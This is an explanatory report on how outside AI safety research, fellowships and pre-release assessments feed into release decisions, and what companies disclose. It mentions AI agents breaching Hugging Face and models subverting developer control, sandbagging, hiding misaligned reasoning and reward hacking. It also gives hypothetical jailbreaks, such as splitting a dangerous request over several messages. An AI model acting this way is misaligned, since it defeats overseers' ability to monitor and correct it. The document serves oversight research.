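# How findings from company-funded AI safety research reach product decisions, and what companies disclose about it

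## What is company-funded outside safety research, and what is unknown about its use?

Company-funded outside safety research is work on the safety of AI models by people an AI company supports but does not employ. The support can be money, access to models or computing credits, and a scheme that provides it is an outside safety programme. The researchers look for ways a model could do harm through misuse, error or behaviour its developer did not intend, and many publish what they find. The company alone makes the product decisions, which are decisions about whether to release, delay, change, restrict or withdraw a model or a feature. Outsiders find it hard to tell how often the research affects those decisions, because companies publish far more about the programmes than about what they did with the results.

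The OpenAI Safety Fellowship shows the difficulty. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 6 April 2026 as a pilot for outside researchers, engineers and practitioners, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support, mentoring from OpenAI and an optional desk at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, California. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) put the stipend at $3,850 a week and the computing support at up to $15,000 a month. Over twenty-one weeks, that comes to about $80,000 in stipend and perhaps $70,000 in computing support for each fellow. In return, OpenAI expects "a substantial research output" by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). Fellows also get API credits, which are prepaid use of OpenAI's models through its interface for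 software developers, but no access to internal systems.

A fellow on these terms can probe a released model much as a paying customer can. Without internal access, the fellow cannot look up the company's own test results or check afterwards what the company changed because of a finding. Findings can reach the product only through OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI has not described how they would enter product decisions, as John K. Waters noted in Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*. He added that fellows in programmes of this type typically have no direct authority over releases and that their work is generally advisory.

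OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July, so the first cohort should have started work in mid-September. As of late November 2026, the company does not appear to have published who the fellows are, what they are studying or how it will use their results. Fellows have until February to produce results, so the lack of any so far means little. The schedule is a weaker explanation for the lack of a plan to use them, since a company can name the team that will read the papers before they are written.

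*OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after an investigation in The New Yorker said the company had dissolved two internal safety teams. It adds that OpenAI disbanded a third, its Mission Alignment team, in February 2026. The timing does not prove anything about motive, since a programme with mentors, workspace and an application process takes more than a few hours to arrange. But the closures are relevant to whether outside findings get used, because someone inside the company needs the time and standing to act on them, and fewer dedicated teams may mean fewer such people.

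### The kinds of programme

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run a fellowship for longer. It planned its 2024 pilot for 10 to 15 fellows over six months and now takes several cohorts a year. It offered the May and July 2026 cohorts $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, the same amounts Exame reported for OpenAI's programme. The next cohort should start in January 2027 and work for four months in one of five tracks, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). The tracks range from AI safety and security to economics and policy. Fellows mostly use open-source models and public APIs, and aim to produce a public output. Anthropic says more than 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers. That is a good rate for a research programme, but a paper about another developer's open model may have no bearing on any Claude release.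 Neither company links its fellows' work to a particular model launch.

Research grants pay for a project while the researcher stays at a university or other institution. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million in total, and by late January 2026 the company had received more than 1,000 applications and notified the winners. OpenAI also makes grants for research on teenagers' development, and company money reaches researchers through the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute leads. For the mental health grants, OpenAI asked for datasets, tests and scoring guides, or for insights such as mental health slang that automatic filters may miss. Few research results are closer to a usable product change than a list of missed slang, but OpenAI said only that such results "can inform" its safety work, and it named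 no model or feature that would wait for them.

Computing credits are a narrower form of support, because researchers can spend them only on the company's own service. On 24 August, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for further training of models. The credits are for safety research on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download. The company had recently released two such models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. One question it listed was whether safeguards can survive when a user retrains a model to remove them. The company cannot recall copies of Inkling that people have already downloaded, so the answer will come too late for those. It could still shape the next release, though Thinking Machines Lab did not tie the grants to any release.

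Companies arrange pre-release tests around a particular model. Third-party assessors, paid or unpaid, are outside organisations that run these tests or review a company's own. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The outside tests of GPT-5, a 2025 model, covered long stretches of unaided work, scheming and deception, planning laboratory experiments, and offensive hacking. In its questionnaire answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named five assessors for o3, an earlier model: the American and British government institutes for AI safety, and three private organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. They received both early versions of the model and the final launch candidates. After a bad result on an early version, a company can still retrain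 the model, but after a bad result on a launch candidate, its options are mainly to add safeguards, restrict or delay the release, or go ahead.

A company's system card or safety framework could show which of these happened. Companies publish a system card, called a model card for some open-weight models, with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it reports assessors' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge both conditions. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which risks it tests for, what result triggers safeguards and who decides. OpenAI describes the outside tests as a supplement to those required by its own framework, the Preparedness Framework, but that description leaves unclear whether an outside result could trigger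 a safeguard by itself.

In a methodology review, an outsider checks how a company tested a model without repeating the tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the nearest current example, a six-week project by Transluce, a non-profit research lab. From early December 2026, Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices and examine the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model scores well on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve). They will read records of past test runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. They may also run some of their own tests, which would go a little beyond a pure review. The project covers a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and is not a check on any single launch.

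OpenAI announced Transluce's project and three others on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Embedded assessors work inside the company for weeks or months and see material that fellows and ordinary testers do not. Apollo Research's team of six has four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, analyses the internal workings of models, and its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's findings therefore have the most direct route to people who could act on them, but its project is also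 the least like an outside check. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four projects but objected that none of them tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Expert panels usually give advice without running tests. When OpenAI announced the mental-health grants, it wrote that it had worked closely with "leading experts" to train its models to respond more appropriately in sensitive conversations. It didn't say in the announcement how many experts were involved, what they recommended, whether it rejected any of their advice, or which releases the advice affected.

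### Terms, findings and use

A company can separately disclose the terms, findings and use of outside research. The terms are who paid, what access the researchers had and who could block publication. The findings are what the researchers found or recommended. The use is what the company did with a given finding, and why.

Suppose a fellow discovers that a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in a single message but complies when the user spreads the request over five. The company has already published the stipend, the limits on access and the fact that it cannot veto the paper. The fellow publishes the paper, including how often the trick works. Four months later the company releases a new model, and the trick works half as often.

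Nothing in the public record explains the improvement. The company may have retrained the model because of the paper, it may already have been fixing the weakness, or the improvement may be a side effect of an unrelated change. If the trick still worked, outsiders would also be unable to tell whether the company had tried and failed to stop it, had judged the danger small, or had never read the paper. The company could settle the matter with a few lines in the system card saying that it tested for the weakness the fellow reported, retrained the model and measured what remained, and explaining why it released the model anyway. A company that omits those lines can still truthfully call the programme transparent, because it has concealed nothing about the fellowship or the paper.

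The terms of Transluce's agreement with OpenAI are unusually clear. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on requests for further access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Only part of the findings will be public, because OpenAI may ask for redactions and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce describes no commitment by OpenAI to respond to the report or to say publicly what it changed.

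Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected to the control that such terms give the company, including the power in many cases to approve the assessors' teams and choose which employees they may speak to. The objection is fair, and readers can weigh it because the assessors published the terms. But even if assessors had full access and wrote an excellent report, the public might still not know what OpenAI did with the findings.

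### Who has reason to ask

Someone in distress who turns to a chatbot benefits from a published study of its failures only if the company has fixed them in the version that person is using. If the company decided not to fix them, the user might want to know that and choose another product.

To judge a company's conduct, regulators need to know what it knew and how it responded. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The state's attorney general alleged that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and that OpenAI had a culture of putting growth ahead of safety, ITPro reported. No court has yet tested these allegations. To prove or rebut such a claim, an official or company would have to show which warnings arrived before a decision and what followed from them, and a list of papers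 and grants does not contain that information.

Outside researchers have their own reasons for wanting to know how a company used their findings. They need to know whether a problem still exists before they spend another year on it, and a fellow without internal access cannot check. They also lend the company their reputations, and can hardly judge whether doing so is worthwhile if they never learn what the company did with their advice.

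There are reasonable arguments against asking companies to disclose how they use all the outside research they fund. Fellowships and grants exist partly to train people and build a field, so it would be excessive to expect a company to account for every paper it helped fund. Some disclosures would also help attackers, such as an exact description of a safeguard that only partly works. These objections are much weaker for pre-release tests, which a company commissions to learn about a model it is about to launch.

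OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by thezvi, the information Transluce receives would include "information on how evaluation results inform model release decisions". They have not finalised the details. The evaluations are OpenAI's own, so Transluce might learn how the company uses its internal tests but not how it uses outside findings. How much of this Transluce could make public is also undecided.

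## How does an outside finding reach the people who decide on a release?

An outside finding reaches a release decision only if someone at the company receives it, someone checks it, and someone puts it into the documents the decision-makers read. They then weigh it with everything else they know, and the company changes something or leaves things as they are. Each step can leave a record, but outsiders see few of these records.

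### The steps inside the company

Suppose an outside tester finds, shortly before a launch, that a model will help plan a cyberattack if the user claims to be a security consultant. She sends a dated report to her contact at the company and keeps a copy. Her contract determines how much of it the public will see. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that evaluate AI safety, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents in July and August 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two groups had agreed to this and given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information.

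People without a contract can also report problems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists support tickets, external reporting forms and the press among the ways the company may learn of a safety incident, and the company sorts such reports under an internal response plan. But the plan is for incidents, and a paper showing that a model could misbehave under certain conditions may not count as one.

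A research or safety team then has to judge whether it can reproduce the finding, how much harm could follow, and whether the weakness remains in the version the company plans to release. This work produces test logs, tickets and chat messages, which normally only employees can read. Even the assessors now embedded at OpenAI will miss much of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the company's messaging tool. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

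According to the announcement that thezvi quotes, Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that her team had set a finding aside, and neither condition was met, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limited its conclusions.

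It is also unclear who at OpenAI judges outside findings. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the work has moved, an outside researcher's old contact may no longer be the right one.

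The finding must next become part of the evidence for the decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two main documents. A Capabilities Report gives the results of the company's tests for dangerous abilities, and a Safeguards Report explains how severe harm could occur, which safeguards would prevent it and how well they work. The tester's discovery belongs in the Safeguards Report because it concerns a safeguard that a false claim can defeat. Outsiders normally see the system card instead of these reports, and it may describe her finding in full, in one sentence or not at all.

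OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a case in which outside judgements became part of the evidence. OpenAI gave a panel of experts a version of its model that answers any request, however harmful. The experts tried out their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI included the exercise in its overall assessment of GPT-5 and of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user, and reported it in both system cards. Readers can't tell from this account whether the scores influenced anyone's decision.

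OpenAI promises to document its internal advisory group's decision and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. For major releases, OpenAI is also supposed to publish its reasoning for the decision, though it may redact or summarise it.

If the company acts on the finding, outsiders may be able to see the change. They can test a released model for the weakness, but they can't easily check a repair to an internal system. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

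A decision to change nothing is harder to see. It would most likely be recorded in a document that OpenAI promises to write for each model its governance framework covers. The document is meant to justify why the remaining risk is acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. OpenAI does not promise in the framework to publish the justification, although it says it publishes details of its risk assessments in system cards or other launch reports.

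### Who decides, and how much outside advice counts

OpenAI works under both frameworks. It published the governance framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had apparently not published a replacement by late November, so the April 2025 version is probably still in force.

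Under that version, the two reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find the safeguards sufficient and recommend release, ask for more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The chief executive or a designee then makes "all final decisions", including how much remaining risk to accept. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group.

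Only the board ranks above the chief executive in this process, and it may reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. The committee belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and is chaired by Zico Kolter, according to the Foundation. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, OpenAI's restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require directors of the new corporation to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. A director who learned of a serious outside finding would therefore have good grounds to act on it, even at commercial cost. But neither framework gives outside researchers a direct way to tell the directors what they have found.

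OpenAI's frameworks allow the advisory group to seek outside advice, but they don't oblige the group to ask for it or the chief executive to follow it. The group "may opt to get independent expert opinion", which will be "one part of the holistic evidence" it reviews. In the governance framework, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". OpenAI will arrange outside tests of a model's dangerous abilities if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The firmest commitment is that an expert opinion, once provided to the group, "will form part of the analysis" it receives. This ensures that the group gets the opinions it asked for, but it doesn't cover findings that nobody requested.

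Anthropic's process centres on written Risk Reports, which since version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* have set out the risks the company sees and its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. The latest version of the policy (2026) appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what already exists. The Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who help choose its board. An independent third party must review the report if Anthropic deems it "significantly redacted" and the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar.

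Under those terms, Anthropic could have gone a long time without a compulsory outside review. In version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power "to request external review of Risk Reports" and to approve the choice of reviewers. It also formally required regular briefings to the Trust. This differs from OpenAI, where the people running the process decide whether to consult outsiders, because the Trust is outside Anthropic's management and can insist on a review. The new powers do not oblige Anthropic to adopt the reviewer's recommendations. However, where the Trust must approve the report, the trustees could presumably refuse after a negative review.

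Google DeepMind, the third large developer with a long-standing policy of this type, also kept the release decision inside the company in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model that reached one of the framework's danger thresholds could be released widely only after an internal governance body judged the written case for its safety adequate. The company may have changed this rule since.

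Permissive wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. OpenAI is an exception on the last point because it names the chief executive. The scores predate policy rewrites by Anthropic and others, and they measure written policy, which may differ from practice. But OpenAI's May 2026 framework still used "may" and "as appropriate", wording that lets a company ignore an outside finding without breaking its own rules.

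### Tests before a launch and papers after it

Pre-release tests are a regular part of this process. At OpenAI, every model that the Preparedness Framework covers first goes through automated tests. If the results leave the Safety Advisory Group unsure, it can request a "deep dive," which may include tests by outside assessors. The group can then consider those results before making its recommendation. The assessor knows which model is under review and roughly when the company will decide, and someone at the company is waiting for the results. The company can still discount them, but it would have trouble claiming that it never received them.

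Papers from fellowships and grants lack these advantages, as the dates of the OpenAI Safety Fellowship show. OpenAI began rolling out its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, AFP reported. The fellowship was due to start eleven days later. On 5 November, the company introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a security model listed on its *Safety* news page. A fellow who studies Astra until the programme ends in February will deliver results five months after Astra's rollout began and three months after GPT-6 Cyber appeared. Peer review could add several more months.

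The fellow's paper also has no named recipient. The fellow's mentor at OpenAI will presumably read it and can send it to the advisory group or a product team if the result seems important. A mentor busy with the next model may not do so, and neither framework has a rule that would then get the paper to anyone else.

Under OpenAI's stated policies, findings could affect how it handles models already on sale. If it finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected, OpenAI says it will validate that evidence and review whether the safeguards suffice. In the governance framework, it commits to updating its report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". For its most capable models, it will consider every six months whether an update is due, but it can skip one if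 it plans to release a more capable model within a month. It also lists "commissioned research reports" and "public research" among the sources it may rely on.

These openings favour research on specific safeguards over research on language models in general. OpenAI has undertaken to check a finding such as that a particular safeguard in Astra fails one time in five. A paper on why language models tend to flatter their users may be better science, but it would not trigger a review under either framework.

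A result that comes too late for one release can still affect later models, and that may be how most fellowship work has any influence. Tests can be especially useful because a company can rerun them on every new model. The outside assessments of GPT-5 included METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete and the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Outsiders had built both, and both were by then part of pre-launch testing. If a fellow finishes a benchmark in February and OpenAI adopts it, it will also be part of the testing before every later release.

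### Decisions that come before the release

Even a pre-release test may come too late for the first important decision, because companies use models internally before they sell them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collected examples of internal deployment. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic wrote that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Before that wide use of Mythos Preview began, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), so an outside finding would have had to arrive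 within a day to affect the decision to begin.

The internal decision matters because companies use models at this stage to help build other models. Charnock and colleagues warn that a faulty model could put exploitable flaws into the company's code, distort its safety research or corrupt the training data for its successor. Withholding the model from customers would not undo this damage.

OpenAI made several such decisions in August 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, and with early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that it also kept its largest planned training run on hold and stopped much internal work on Astra until staff had moved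 it to more secure systems. Astra was not yet on sale, and the fellows had not started.

A few outsiders have worked early enough to affect release decisions. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The embedded assessments at OpenAI will also cover training and internal use. Fellows without internal access can't do this work, and they may not know which models a company is using.

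Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report on models they use internally for sensitive work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems. The reports would cover the models' capabilities, what staff use them for, the safeguards and the internal rules. Knowing that companies will resist a long list, the authors pick out four disclosures to start with:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
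- how far the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- which safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and by what methods

Under the proposal, companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. The proposal favors these reports over a section in each system card because internal use continues between launches, and some of it never leads to a particular product.

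They concede that reports could reveal research strategy to competitors, and that figures showing a shift of computing power towards internal research could push rivals to speed up. A detailed account of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. Companies might also examine their own practices less closely if they had to publish what they found. For most of these problems, the proposed remedy is to publish a general summary and give the details in confidence to regulators or trusted assessors. The authors accept that this would not protect a company from a regulator that dislikes what it reads, and that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports.

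The paper nevertheless argues that companies have little incentive to mislead, since a false statement would stay on record and regulators could hold it against them later. This seems optimistic, because the record deters a company only if someone is likely to discover that the statement is false, and the paper itself describes how hard that would be without access to the internal models.

None of their proposed questions is about what a company did with an outside finding. The closest is about how a company reviews and updates its internal practices, and they mention outside audits as one example. But the reports could help outside findings arrive sooner. If a company disclosed that a model was writing much of its training code and that people reviewed only a small share of the changes, a fellow could look for the same kinds of error in a public model from the same family. The results might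 then arrive while the company was still deciding how far to trust the internal model.

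## What may funded researchers publish, and who has to approve it?

Researchers who test an unreleased OpenAI model under contract need the company's written approval before publishing the results. Those who study a model already on sale generally have more freedom, and those with an OpenAI grant may not have to publish at all. These terms affect whether the public learns of a finding and whether the researcher can say how the company responded.

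### OpenAI's contracts with assessors

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with third-party assessors who test models before release. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual assessors may have signed different terms. The terms for fellows and grant recipients may also differ.

Under the main clause, assessors keep the right to use their work for research, teaching and academic publication, on three conditions. The use can't be commercial, it can't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance permission, and the assessor must send OpenAI the text and get written approval before publishing. OpenAI can therefore refuse publication, and the excerpts contain no deadline for its answer, no limit on its grounds for refusing and no duty to give reasons.

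Confidential information includes anything assessors learn about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research during the work, as well as their own work product and the terms of the contract. It also includes the outputs of any version or snapshot of a model that is not public on the day the assessor proposes to publish.

These definitions would greatly affect what the tester in the earlier example could publish. She found that a model helps plan a cyberattack if the user claims to be a security consultant, but she tested an early snapshot. Suppose OpenAI told her that it had retrained the model because of her report, and the released version now refuses. She can test that version like any customer, and one excerpt exempts non-commercial research on public versions from the confidentiality rules. But the snapshot never went on sale, so her original result and what OpenAI told her about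 the retraining stay confidential after the launch. Without permission, she could report that the released version refuses, but not that an earlier version complied or why it changed.

The same clauses would protect OpenAI if it had ignored her. She could show that the released model still had the weakness, but not that the company knew about it before launch.

She might not be able to tell readers which rule kept her from saying more, because the contract's terms are confidential too. OpenAI eased this problem by publishing the excerpts, since the duty of confidence doesn't cover public information. It still covers any terms the company has not published.

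Under one excerpt, the duty of confidence ends two years after OpenAI shares the information, though it is unclear whether the need for approval ends as well. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in about thirteen months, so an account that a tester published after two years would probably concern a model that few people still used. It could help a historian or a court, but would come too late for most customers.

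Assessors must keep trade secrets confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. This rule could cover the most useful part of an assessor's account, because explaining how OpenAI fixed a weakness may reveal how its training or safeguards work. Assessors may disclose what a law or court order requires, but they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

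OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Confidentiality is a good reason for some kind of review, because assessors may see unreleased models, internal test results and the models' written reasoning, and a company that couldn't protect this material would probably share less of it. Accuracy is a weaker reason for a veto, because a company can point out an error or publish a reply. A disagreement about how dangerous a result is can also easily be mistaken for a dispute about facts.

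OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and some decline. It states that "no payment is ever contingent on the results" of an assessment. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an assessor may still worry about not being invited back after an unfavourable one. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies, which have no uniform rules to follow.

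Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft do not appear to have published comparable excerpts from their contracts with assessors, so their terms could be stricter or more generous than OpenAI's. OpenAI gets most of the criticism here partly because it published some of its terms.

### Publication review in practice

METR has described how OpenAI reviewed two METR reports, including one on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Before the release, OpenAI had retrained the model to be dangerous to find out what a malicious user could achieve, and METR made 17 recommendations about the method. METR says that OpenAI's review of this post did not change METR's conclusions, but that METR made one material edit at the company's request.

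METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding when a model's abilities count as "High" under the Preparedness Framework. In discussing OpenAI's response to this recommendation, METR mentioned differences between the company's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential, so METR removed the reference at its request. METR could still write that OpenAI had not published clear criteria, and it could tell readers about the edit. But the edit removed one of the few kinds of evidence that could show outsiders what changed after METR gave its advice.

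The other report covered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that METR tested over two weeks in November 2025. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that these staff would check for confidential material and not alter METR's judgements about risk. METR says the review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone.

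METR warned readers that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing any judgement about risk based on confidential material. It said the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". But it welcomed the arrangement as a pilot and thought companies could reasonably check reports for sensitive technical details.

METR also had to rely on OpenAI for some of its evidence. The day after receiving access, it sent the company a list of questions about the model and how OpenAI used it. Five days later it had answers to the most critical ones. OpenAI's assurances included the following:

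- it had not artificially suppressed the abilities METR was measuring
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results
- it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work inside the company

METR had not verified these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. If the first were false, METR might have underestimated what the model could do. The last is about internal deployment, which a tester would struggle to check without access to OpenAI's systems. METR did look for contrary evidence by reading some of the model's reasoning. It found no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming, but described this evidence as weak.

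Confidentiality also limited how far METR could explain its forecast. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 42 minutes. It then projected how far OpenAI's models might improve over the next six months, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had already been using similarly capable models internally for 60 days before the release. In the worst case, the models could complete tasks of about 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR chose a more cautious upper limit of 20 hours, which was still below the level it thought necessary for the catastrophic risks it was studying. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information relevant to the 60-day assumption. METR could tell readers that it believed the limit was justified, but it could not disclose that information.

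OpenAI seems to have used its approval power lightly in both cases, but readers know about them because both ended in publication. If OpenAI refused to approve a report, the assessor might need permission to disclose the refusal. The Codex-Max report also reached a reassuring conclusion, so it is poor evidence of how OpenAI would treat a finding that a model was too dangerous to release. The gpt-oss post is better evidence, because OpenAI approved it with METR's criticism of its criteria intact.

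### Grants with fewer conditions

Researchers who study released models need less confidential information, and OpenAI's published terms for them are looser. In September 2026, OpenAI offered $5 million for research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project. According to its *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), a panel of "internal experts and advisors" chooses the winners. The panel considers, among other things, whether the findings could become guidance for models, products or safeguards, and how well the work complements OpenAI's own research. It also considers whether a team can produce trustworthy findings regardless of whether they favour AI companies.

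Every team must give OpenAI an interim update in early 2027 and a final report at the end. The final report must cover methods, results, limitations and any recommendations the findings support, including those for technology companies. OpenAI strongly encourages researchers to make their findings public but does not make this a condition of funding.

A team could therefore tell OpenAI that a safeguard fails for fourteen-year-olds and never tell anyone else. Most academics want to publish, so this may not happen often. But a researcher who hopes for another grant has some reason to include an unwelcome result in the final report and not publish it.

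In the announcement, OpenAI does not claim a veto over publication, but it says recipients may have to sign a grant agreement, which could contain one. OpenAI will receive written recommendations, but it does not promise to respond to the reports or say which recommendations it adopts.

OpenAI was due to notify the winners by 13 November 2026. It does not appear to have announced the awards, so outsiders cannot yet tell who will do the research or which of OpenAI's products they will study.

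OpenAI has accepted firmer terms elsewhere. *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, which it published on 12 November, describes a $2 million contribution to a research network under an international coalition for children's rights. OpenAI had signed the coalition's charter at the Paris Peace Forum that week. Under these terms, research teams control their conclusions, and their findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive, so a team that found a safeguard did not work could not report this to OpenAI alone.

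Funders can also let others choose the projects. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a British-led research fund, and said its money would not influence the fund's existing process for selecting projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Leaving the choice to others makes it harder for a company to avoid awkward questions by declining to fund them. Neither arrangement appears to oblige OpenAI to respond to what the researchers find.

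### The assessors' own standard

Assessors have tried to agree on minimum terms among themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, has issued AEF-1, a standard for the access, independence and transparency that a third-party evaluation needs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates the standard's first version to December 2025 and credits it to Conrad Stosz and colleagues. Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, chairs the Forum, and his co-authors include staff of METR and SecureBio.

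Under AEF-1, the company that provides the system must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. Evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. They also complete a checklist covering, for example, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) points to early adoption of the AEF-1 standard by three assessors, Transluce, METR and SecureBio. The Forum does not name an AI company that has adopted it. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They signed in a personal capacity and endorsed the letter's own conditions, so their signatures do not commit any organisation to AEF-1.

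The signatories want assessors to have much more freedom than OpenAI's contract excerpts give them. Assessors would keep full editorial control, and companies could redact material only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. These grounds don't include factual accuracy, which is one of OpenAI's reasons for reviewing publications. Assessors would also disclose the broader terms of the evaluation and have direct access to the company's board.

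The signatories also want companies to let assessors report where their conclusions differ from those of the company's employees. An assessor could then tell the public that the company had rejected a finding, even if the company didn't want to explain why. The signatories ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but they do not ask companies to publish what they did with each finding.

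Control over an assessor's notes can matter as much as control over the final report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that contracts cover how evaluators store, keep and delete notes, and mentions escrow, where a third party holds them. It warns that too much control by the developer could undermine an assessment's independence or credibility. Notes could be important evidence in a later dispute about whether the company was warned, and an assessor who had to leave them on a company laptop might not be able to produce them.

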